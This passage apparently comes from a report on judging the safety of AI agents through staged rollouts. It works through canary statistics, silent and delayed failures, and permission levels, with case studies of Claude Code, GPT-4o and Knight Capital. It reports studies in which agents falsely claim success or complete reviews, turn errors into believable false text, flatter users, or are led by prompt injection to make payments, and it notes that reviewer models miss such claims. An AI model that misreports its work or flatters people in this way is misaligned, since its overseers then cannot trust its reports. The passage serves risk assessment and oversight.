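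Bishop and colleagues make three assumptions. Each run is independent and has the same unchanging chance of a mishap, there have been no mishaps so far, and before operation began the assessor had some probability *P* that the system contained no dangerous fault at all. The assessor need not say anything about how bad a faulty system would be, because the method takes the worst case. If a faulty system would have got through the past record with probability *x*, then by Bayes' theorem the chance of getting through a further period *k* times as long is

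(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

and the method uses whichever *x* makes this smallest. With *P* at 90% and a future five times as long as the past, the worst case is a fault that had a 69% chance of staying hidden until now and has only a 16% chance of staying hidden for the next period. Even then, the chance of no mishap is 94%. For a future only as long as the past, it is 97%.

The result depends only on *P* and on the ratio of future to past operation. Bishop and colleagues tabulate how large *P* has to be:

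| Next period, as a multiple of the clean record | *P* needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The bottom row shows that a short record adds almost nothing to confidence about a very long future period. The record adds much more near the top, where an assessor who starts at 50% can be 95% confident about a period a fifth as long as the one already completed.

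The retailer's schedule of one day at each stage is much more aggressive than that. The 5% day has five times as many tasks as the day before it. The 25% day has about four times as many as all the earlier days combined, and the first day at full release has about three times as many. To be 95% confident each time that the next stage will be clean, the company must have been about 92% sure at the start that the agent had no such fault. For the same confidence, a company that started out 50% sure would have to limit each stage to a fifth as many tasks as all the earlier stages combined.

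The same evidence also covers less time as the rollout widens. Suppose the agent has had 30 clean days at 1%, or 60,000 tasks, and *P* is 92%. The company can then be 95% confident about the next 300,000 tasks, which take 150 days at 1% and 30 days at 5%, but only a day and a half at full release. Bishop and colleagues find a milder version of this effect in a vehicle fleet that grows by the same number each month. The total distance driven grows with the square of time, so one clean year supports about another year and a half, not the five years it would support if the fleet stayed the same size. If a manufacturer suddenly quadruples production in year five, the supported period falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and doesn't recover until year eight. Raising production in two steps makes the dip smaller. Most agents can go from 1% to 100% with one change to a flag, a much sharper increase than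 opening a new factory.

The method's weak point for agents is *P*, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think a simple, well-verified safety monitor on a mining truck could plausibly have none, but not the full driving system of a consumer car. An agent that reads free-text complaints is more like the driving system. If the company is certain that the agent will sometimes fail, *P* is zero and the method guarantees nothing, however long the agent has run without failing.

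In a looser version, the assessor only has to believe that the failure rate is very low. Being 92% sure that the agent errs less than once in ten million tasks is almost as good as being 92% sure it never errs, as long as the company plans to run only about 100,000 tasks, which is half a day at full traffic. To run more tasks than that, the company needs other evidence, such as simulated tasks and checks on the software around the agent, to justify a lower failure rate or more confidence in the rate.

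A single mishap also destroys the confidence the method has built. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for a car, which should have no serious accident early in its driving. It is less reasonable for an agent that is allowed some failures. If the company accepts 1 failure in 50,000 tasks, an acceptable agent still has about a 10% chance of failing in its first 5,000. An agent ten times worse has a 37% chance of completing the same 5,000 without a failure. Bishop and colleagues say they plan to extend the method to cover the period when mishaps are too rare for ordinary statistics but too common to treat as disqualifying.

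Bishop and colleagues say their model holds with certainty only if neither the system nor its use changes, and that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will eventually drive. If a developer can show that a change doesn't reduce safety, earlier evidence still counts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work on this approach, including methods for when there is little data from after the change.

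In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean driving scenarios under the old conditions provide about as much evidence as 120 under the new ones. With 200 clean scenarios under the new conditions, adding the old 1,000 raises confidence only from 84% to 90%. The example also assumes that the new conditions are probably easier, with difficult scenarios making up 9% of driving instead of 14%. An agent that gains permission to send money is moving towards harder conditions, so the company would have less reason to give its earlier tasks even that much weight.

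## What happens when a failure is silent or delayed?

The retailer calculated its 75 days of canary by assuming that somebody notices every failure immediately. But many of an agent's mistakes are silent failures, which trigger no error, alarm or complaint, or delayed failures, which become visible only after the observation period has ended. The retailer can redo the calculation to account for both.

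### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose, as before, that the support agent pays a stranger once in 50,000 tasks, but that somebody notices only one such payment in ten, a detection rate, *d*, of 0.1. The company then sees a failure once in 500,000 tasks. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the canary needs about 1.5 million tasks instead of 150,000, which takes 750 days instead of 75 at 2,000 tasks a day. On average, the first report arrives after 250 days, by which time the agent has paid about ten strangers.

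A clean record also rules out less when some failures go unnoticed. Zero reported failures in *n* runs puts the rate of noticed failures, *pd*, below 3/*n*, so the true rate *p* could be as high as 3/(*nd*), where *d* is the share of failures noticed. If one failure in ten is noticed, the bound on *p* after a clean first day at 1% is 1 in 67 instead of 1 in 667, which would allow 3,000 failures a day at full traffic. With one day at each stage, the chance of a warning during the three limited stages falls from 71% to 12%.

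A company can allow for a low detection rate if it knows roughly what the rate is, but it can't work out the rate from the canary's own figures. If two mistakes are reported, there may have been only two, or there may have been 200. To find out, somebody has to audit a sample of outcomes, including tasks that nobody complained about.

A control group solves only part of this problem. If people notice the same fraction *d* of mistakes in both groups, the comparison is fair but needs 1/*d* times as many tasks. At *d* = 0.1, the 235,000 runs per group from the earlier example become 2.35 million. If the detection rates differ, the comparison can favor the worse version. Suppose the old version makes 20 mistakes in 100,000 tasks and customers notice half of them. The new version makes 40, but explains each one so confidently that customers notice only a tenth. The company gets ten complaints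 about the old version and four about the new one, so it widens the new version's release even though that version makes twice as many mistakes.

### Failures that surface late

Now suppose people eventually notice every failure, but after an average of 30 days. In the simplest model the delay is exponential, meaning that a hidden failure has the same chance of coming to light every day, here about 3%. The canary runs for seven days with tasks spread evenly. A failure that happens *t* days before the end has surfaced by then with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/30), which is 21% for a failure at the very start and almost nothing for one on the last afternoon. The average over the week is

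1 − (30/7) × (1 − e^(−7/30)) ≈ 0.11

so about 11% of the failures have surfaced when the canary ends. The other 89% come to light after the company has decided whether to widen the release.

Running the canary for 30 days raises the share of failures detected to only 37%, because new tasks keep adding hidden failures. It works better to stop sending tasks to the new version after the first week and then wait. This soak period raises the share to 67% after another 30 days and to 95% after about 86. Few companies will hold a finished agent for three months, and if they do, a supplier may have replaced the underlying model by then, so the test would have to start again.

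A canary is especially likely to miss failures that are both silent and delayed, because the two effects multiply. A failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks will probably show up on the canary's first day if people notice every failure immediately. If they notice only one in ten, after an average delay of 30 days, there is an 86% chance that a seven-day canary will end before the company hears of any of the about 14 failures that occur during it. At full release, the same failure would happen 200 times a day.

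Google's rule that a canary must last at least as long as one unit of work is necessary but not sufficient for agents that run for days. Suppose half of an agent's tasks take an hour and half take five days. A seven-day canary satisfies the rule, but by the time it ends, nearly all the short tasks have finished, while the only long tasks that have finished are those that began in the first two days. If 1% of short tasks and 10% of long ones fail, the true failure rate is 5.5%, but the rate among finished tasks is 3%. The company can avoid this underestimate by judging only the tasks that began in the first two days and waiting for all of them to finish.

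Google also advises that when work passes through several stages, each unit should stay with workers from the same pool, canary or control. An agent session that starts on the old version on Friday and resumes on the new one on Monday belongs to neither pool.

It can be unclear when a unit of work ends. The refund agent's run takes a minute, but the customer may not check their card statement for a month. Google suggests measuring the quality of the processing as well as its speed, and says that what counts as quality depends entirely on the application.

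### Who could notice, and when

How long a failure stays hidden depends on who comes across it and whether that person has any reason to speak up.

| Failure | Who could notice | When | What the error graph shows meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted record | The next person or program to use the record | At the next use, perhaps months later | A successful write |
| Missed step | Whoever was expecting the result | When they look for it | A completed task |
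| Wrong but plausible report | Somebody who checks it against the source | Often never | A normal answer |
| Leaked data | The recipient, or later the victim | When somebody uses the data, if then | A successful request |

A corrupted record does no harm until somebody relies on it. If the support agent saves a wrong delivery address, the customer finds out when the next parcel goes to the wrong place. Similarly, an update to Microsoft's Azure deleted a folder, and the damage appeared only after a customer's own upgrade. Agents also read the records they write, so an error can carry over into their later work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding session in which the agent added four items to a list of six and recorded the total as 14. The user asked how six had become 14, and the agent corrected its status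 file. Without that question, the next session would have started from the wrong number.

People discover missed steps when they look for the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, paraphrases a user who later found that the agent had never updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. In 679 of the complaints, or 10.3%, the agent misreported its own actions. Someone who checked three of those 15 files at random would have had an 80% chance of missing the one that wasn't updated.

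An agent can give a wrong but plausible report because a tool gave it bad data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers cases in which a tool returns a well-formed reply with the usual success code but a wrong number. In tests with such replies, agents without safeguards gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Warnings barely helped, and when a second model flagged the result as suspect, the agent still reported it in 77.4% of those runs. Telling agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, although the effect varied a lot between models.

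The agent can also hide an error that the software did report. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs for eight weeks and documented 22 incidents. At least 28 times, an error signal failed to reach a person in a form they could act on, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. In Wu's view, the most dangerous cases were those in which the language model turned the error into fluent, believable text and sent that to the user. Wu studied only one system, but ordinary software has no equivalent of this failure, since a program that fails to fetch a weather report doesn't write a believable false one in its place.

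The first person to notice a data leak may have the most reason to keep quiet about it. A security hole can also go unexploited for a long time. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-related programming tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code could pass its tests and still omit a security requirement. In a canary release, those 170 runs would look like successes until somebody found one of the holes.

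### How often agents claim success on failed work

When an agent misses a step or reports its work wrongly, the first account anyone gets is usually the agent's own. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often that account is false in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. A program judged each task by comparing the final state of the database with what the customer's request required, without relying on the agent's messages. The agents failed 1,730 tasks. In 616 of these (36%), the agent claimed success in its closing message, for example by saying it had processed a refund when no refund existed. In 44%, the agent admitted failure or passed the customer to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and hand labels matched this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

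In the retail conversations, the agents failed 22% of the time and admitted it in only 28% of those failures. A retailer that counted only admitted failures would record a failure rate of about 6%. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so switching models could greatly change the recorded rate even if the agent failed just as often.

In the telecom tasks, false claims made up only 3% of failures, against 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks. This may be because the simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, as a person can when told that their phone works again. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since there was only one such setting and it contained 15 false claims. The explanation fits the table above and suggests that the retailer will learn more from a canary on tasks where the customer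 can see the outcome at once.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested newer models on work that nobody had sabotaged. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service before release, and recorded which files each agent opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if the agent read a single line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent still missed at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading was 59% for Claude Opus 5, the lowest of the 12 models, and 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

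Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that had touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their users knew to look again. A new version that stopped admitting gaps would therefore draw fewer follow-up questions in a canary release and could look like an improvement.

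These rates come from five scenarios that the researchers designed to make thorough review difficult, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates would probably be lower for short refund requests.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions that programmers had published from their real work with coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. Among the episodes whose resolution appeared in the log, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%, and 91% were resolved only after the developer objected. The number of episodes per message fell over the period, but the share involving false reports grew, so the agents' reliability improved faster than the accuracy of their reports.

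Tang and colleagues could count only the failures that somebody objected to. Yang and colleagues checked every claim in 435 work reports from similar sessions against the agent's logs, whether or not the user had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Neither study reports the share of false claims that users noticed, which is the detection rate the retailer needs.

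Many of the false reports came with real evidence that didn't support the claim. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its change to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the health check had run on the previous version. A canary relies on this kind of signal, so a health check run on the old version would have passed the new one.

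A company might ask a second model to read the conversations and find the false claims. This worked badly in Advani's tests because the reviewing models took confident language as evidence of success. If staff could re-check one conversation in ten, the best reviewing model would have led them to 13% of the false claims. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies would have led them to 72%, though half of its alarms were false. The reviewing models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can do better with the right material. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the agent's logs. It caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when it was given the same logs and only asked to find unfaithful claims. Even the better detector depends on what the logs contain, and a payment to the wrong person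 may look the same in a log as a payment to the right one.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got noticeably worse for some users in March and April 2026, and the company took weeks to find out why. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model. The model and its API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Who met it |
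|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Reasoning effort sets how long the model thinks before it acts, and at the high setting it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the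 default, and after more complaints the company reversed the change.

The second change was meant to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has the reasons for its previous edits at each step. Anthropic also stores recent conversations temporarily, which makes the next request cheaper, and deletes them after a period of inactivity. The stored copy would be gone if a user came back after an hour, so the engineers decided to remove the old reasoning once at that point and send a shorter request.

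Because of a bug, the program removed the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was partway through using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Because of the repeated removals, requests also no longer matched the stored copies, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected.

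The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and he estimated in a blog note of the same name, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), that he spends more time in them than in new ones. A tester who opens a new session, tries a feature and closes it never meets the condition, so repeating this test would not reveal the fault.

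Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One was a change to message queuing on Anthropic's servers that only its staff had. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Many staff were using a different build for trying out new features. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

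The three changes reached different users at different times. Someone who complained on 1 April might have had the lower effort setting, the idle-session bug, both or neither. Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, but the agent kept forgetting things for people with idle sessions for three more days. The third change arrived less than a week after that bug was fixed. Microsoft's Gandalf assigns blame by matching the start of a fault to a recent update on the same machines, but these problems had no single start to match. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could hardly tell the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem.

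The third change told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

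The earlier arithmetic about rare failures doesn't apply to a 3% drop. If an agent's success rate fell from 70% to 67%, two groups of about 3,800 tasks each would show it with 80% power, or about 7,600 each if the drop is 3% of the original rate. The retailer's small canary handles that many in two to four days, provided that somebody can score each task reliably. Anthropic had enough traffic to detect the decline but lacked a measure that showed it. The idle-session bug also made stored copies useless, which computers count automatically. Comparing the cost per turn of resumed sessions with and without the change would probably have exposed the bug within a day or so.

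Users supplied the evidence instead, by using the feedback command and posting examples that engineers could reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. The symptoms she reported match the postmortem, though not all of her claims do. InfoQ also quotes a user who pointed out that someone working with the agent sees a decline in quality and corrects it, while in an automated pipeline it goes unnoticed until several tasks later. Even these expert users, who were watching the agent work, needed weeks to establish that something was wrong.

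Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier group of bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy controls also limit when engineers can view conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects customers but makes the detection rate depend on how many of them complain.

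After the 2026 case, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the agent's instructions, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable. A soak period would have caught the idle-session bug only if people in the first stage left sessions idle and the company compared those sessions separately. Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. When it re-ran the review on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

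### A failure that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and people in a test with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the positive results. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

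OpenAI's user test of GPT‑4o measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Flattering answers do well on all three, so the flattery raised the scores that should have exposed it. OpenAI could have run a test of almost any size, since its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives 500 million weekly users at the time, but a larger test would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

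The update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The user tests therefore measured much the same thing that OpenAI had trained the model to produce. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its community forum, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI has since added a sycophancy evaluation to the release process, and says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the user tests look good.

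Users were right about Claude Code when the evaluations were wrong, but their ratings of GPT-4o were misleading, and a few testers with a vague objection were closer to the truth. Since neither complaints, scores nor experts are reliable in every case, a company has to ask, for each failure it worries about, whether that failure would lower the number it is watching. Suppose the retailer judges its refund agent by customer satisfaction. If the agent starts paying customers £50 more than they are owed, very few will write in, and the satisfaction score will probably go up. Comparing the amount the agent pays out per complaint with the control group's would show the problem quickly.

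## Does success with few permissions predict success with more?

A company can learn only about the mistakes its agent had the power to make, however quickly it notices them. If a retailer's support agent has only drafted refunds for a year, that record puts no upper bound on how often the agent will pay a stranger once it can send money itself. The record still contains useful evidence, but the retailer has to work out which parts of it apply when the agent sends the money.

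### Failures that a new tool makes possible

Giving the same agent to more users is a smaller leap than giving it more permissions. GitLab's *Rollout plan AI builder Beta release* describes a staged release of a feature that writes the configuration files for a project's automated builds and tests. GitLab's own teams and selected partners get it first. All eligible users follow if, among other conditions, the builder causes no severe incident for at least two weeks and at least 95% of its files are valid and will run. Customers' projects may be more unusual than those of GitLab's staff, but the builder does the same job for both, so the first stage may reveal some of the failures that customers would see.

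A new tool adds actions that nobody has observed. Suppose the support agent has three tools, which read a complaint, look up an order and save a draft. A run of ten steps can then use them in 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, different sequences. A fourth tool, for paying refunds, raises the number to about 1,049,000, and 94% of those sequences use the new tool at least once. No sensible agent would follow most of them, so 94% isn't the chance of a failure, but the company has no record of any sequence that uses the refund tool.

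A new tool can also make an existing weakness more harmful. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the language model will read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this attack may produce misleading text in a chatbot, but can cause data theft or irreversible actions in an agent with tools. For a year, a weekly complaint containing the words "approve £500 immediately" might have led the agent to write a silly draft, which an employee deleted. Once the agent can make payments, the same complaint could lead it to pay out £500.

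Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that tests with a limited set of tools may hide an agent's inability to decide when and how to use a larger set. Like Lonkar, they treat an agent with a new tool or reworded instructions as effectively a different agent. They write about groups of agents inside one organization, but this warning applies equally to a single agent. When simulations are imperfect, they suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor that is larger for less realistic tests. This doesn't help with failures that couldn't occur in the test, because their observed rate is zero and stays zero when multiplied.

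### GitHub's ladder and GitLab's levels

GitHub hosts software projects and lets its customers run AI agents on them. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends four steps before letting an agent change a live project freely. The steps differ in what happens to the changes the agent tries to make.

| Step | What happens to the agent's writes | What the company can learn | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
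| Report-only | There are none, only a report | Whether the analysis is sound | Which changes the agent would make |
| Staged | Software skips them and shows a preview | What the agent would do | Whether the changes would work |
| Shadow evaluation | They go to a safe copy | Whether the changes work on the copy | How customers and other live systems would respond |
| Direct writes | They change the live project | What happens in real use | Anything too rare, silent or late to appear yet |

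Staged mode and shadow evaluation are the two forms of shadow mode, and GitHub stresses that they aren't interchangeable. Staged mode is usually enough when the main risk is a bad decision, because people can read the proposals and judge them. Shadow evaluation tests the changes themselves, for example when several runs may act at once or when the agent needs permission to write to another project. In the refund example, staged mode is enough to check that the agent chose the right customer and amount. To learn whether two sessions on the same complaint would pay the customer twice, the retailer needs a copy of the payment system that both sessions can write to.

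A change that looks right in a preview can still fail when it is made for real. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a preview that runs the whole workflow except the writes. Even in live use, the agent doesn't make the changes itself. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, the agent's requests go into a file, and a separate program with the necessary privileges checks them against limits and a list of permitted operations before carrying them out. The identifier the agent gets back confirms only that the system recorded its request, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. If one change fails, any later change that depends on it fails too. An agent could therefore propose five linked changes that all look sensible in the preview, but all five could fail in live use because the project refuses the first. If the agent takes the identifier as a sign of success, it may also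 report all five as done.

Testing an agent in a safe copy misses some problems, because customers won't dispute refunds that exist only in the copy and thieves won't try to collect them. GitHub advises keeping the copy temporary and treating live events, along with later corrections by trusted people, as the truth. It also advises recording who made each correction and saving the agent's predictions when it makes each decision, since reconstructing them from logs may introduce errors.

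GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* sorts agents by how much authority they have. An agent can recommend an action, prepare something such as a code change without applying it, act after a person approves, or act alone within set boundaries and pass exceptions to a person. GitLab warns that testing an agent only at the recommending level gives little evidence of whether it can safely execute changes, and tells teams to test the level they could realistically authorize.

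Its own example follows this advice. The team has to decide whether an agent may diagnose failed builds and prepare fixes. In the pilot, a fix counts as good if it passes the tests and a developer accepts it, and the agent has to cut total effort by at least 25%. Success would justify letting the agent prepare fixes, which is all the team wanted to authorize.

The advice is harder to follow for an agent that will act alone. GitLab also says that granting broad autonomy early adds risk without evidence, but the direct way to test how an agent acts without supervision is to let it do so. GitHub's shadow evaluation partly solves this problem by letting the agent act without approval on a copy. After that, the company can let it act alone on a few low-value live tasks.

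### What an employee's approval hides

When an employee approves every refund, a bad payment happens only if the agent drafts a bad refund and the employee misses it. Let *c* be the share of bad drafts that employees catch. Without the employee, bad payments become 1/(1 − *c*) times as common, even if the agent's drafts stay just as good.

Suppose employees check *n* = 10,000 drafts and no refund goes to the wrong person. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of wrong payments is below 3 in 10,000 for the agent and employees together. If employees catch a share *c* = 95% of bad drafts, the bound for the agent alone is 3/(*n*(1 − *c*)), or 60 in 10,000. If a retailer that pays 10,000 refunds a day stopped checking drafts, its wrong payments could rise from at most three a day to as many as 60, and this would still be consistent with its pilot.

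Oddly, careless approval makes the payment record better evidence about the agent. If employees click "approve" without looking, *c* is zero and a clean record is the agent's doing. If they're diligent, the record may be clean mostly because they caught the agent's mistakes. The approval rate doesn't show which is happening. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests, which could mean that people weren't reading the requests or that about 93% of them were fine. To tell the difference, a company could slip known bad drafts into the queue and count how many of them employees reject.

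A log of corrected drafts is very useful because each correction records a failure that would have reached a customer. But the log contains only the errors that employees recognized, and it gives little evidence of what the agent would have done next. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of its steps and a person corrects each one during mid-run approval, every step starts from a sound position. Without corrections, about 18% of 20-step runs would contain at least one mistake that the agent has to work around or build on, and the pilot has no examples of how the agent handles such mistakes.

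Reid and colleagues raise the same concern about groups of agents. They note that people may be more closely involved in a pilot than in the full deployment, which can hide coordination problems that emerge once people step back. In one of their examples, a personnel agent passes details of new employees to agents that set up computer accounts and pay. In a pilot of such a system, a manager might fill in a missing start date without thinking of it as a failure. The log would then contain no error, and the company wouldn't know that the agents can't ask each other for a missing date.

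People also tend to supervise agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its models. On its public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic attributes this partly to the impracticality of approving every step as the steps multiply. Approval is therefore most likely to lapse in an agent's long, difficult runs, and its supervised record may come mostly from short, easy ones.

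### Why experienced users approve less

Companies aren't the only ones who widen an agent's scope. Individual users of Claude Code decide whether it has to ask before each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

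Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this interpretation, experienced users have seen what the agent does well and direct their attention accordingly.

But habit could explain the figures nearly as well. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people switching off a setting they never liked. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because their tasks are harder. People who had bad results with the product may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

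The growth in the longest runs also fits poorly with the idea that users give agents more autonomy based on evidence. These runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, run length would have jumped at each release. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. If users had been judging each model on its own record, a new model should have made at least some of them cautious again for a while.

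A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives the evidence reading some support. A model rated users' knowledge of their task in about 400,000 sessions. The agent typically took about five actions per prompt from a novice and 12 per prompt from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. So the people who got more work out of each instruction were also better placed to judge it. However, the ratings measured knowledge of the task, not how long someone had used the product. The model also inferred expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

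Neither study settles the question, because neither compares how often things went wrong for the same users before and after they stopped approving actions. If a company widens an agent's permissions because its users increasingly trust the agent, it is relying on their judgment without knowing the basis for it. Even well-founded trust in a coding agent may not apply to other work, such as issuing refunds, where a retailer can't run a test to see whether the customer deserved the money. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before release.

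### A flag that started nine-year-old code

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after it reused an old feature flag, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled with the SEC, the US markets regulator, without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had written new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code went into the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. For the new code, Knight reused a flag that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. It had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again.

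Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check. The exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the flag probably had no real orders to act on during the staged days. When the orders came, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, it made over four million trades in about 45 minutes.

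Knight then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which looks like an ordinary rollback. But the flag was still on for incoming orders, and Power Peg was still on those servers, so it started there too. The firm's limits didn't stop the trading either. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order.

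The failure was immediate and obvious, and a few test orders with the flag on would probably have exposed it if one had reached the affected server. If ten test orders are spread at random over eight servers, there is a 74% chance that at least one reaches a given server.

An agent's permissions can work like Knight's flag. A refund tool may have been in the agent's software since an earlier version of the payment system. When somebody gives the agent permission to use it, the tool runs under conditions that nobody has tested, and the agent's long record of good drafts never involved it. Knight's unconnected limit is also a warning about GitLab's highest level, at which an agent acts within boundaries, because a boundary helps only if software enforces it before the agent acts.

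### When a good record carries over

Still, an agent's earlier record is some evidence of how it will perform with a new permission. To draft a refund correctly, the agent has to understand the complaint, find the right order, recover when the order system returns an error, and follow the shop's rules about amounts, and it needs the same abilities to pay the refund. If it misreads one complaint in 500 while drafting, it will probably misread about one in 500 while paying, provided that its model, instructions and mix of complaints stay the same.

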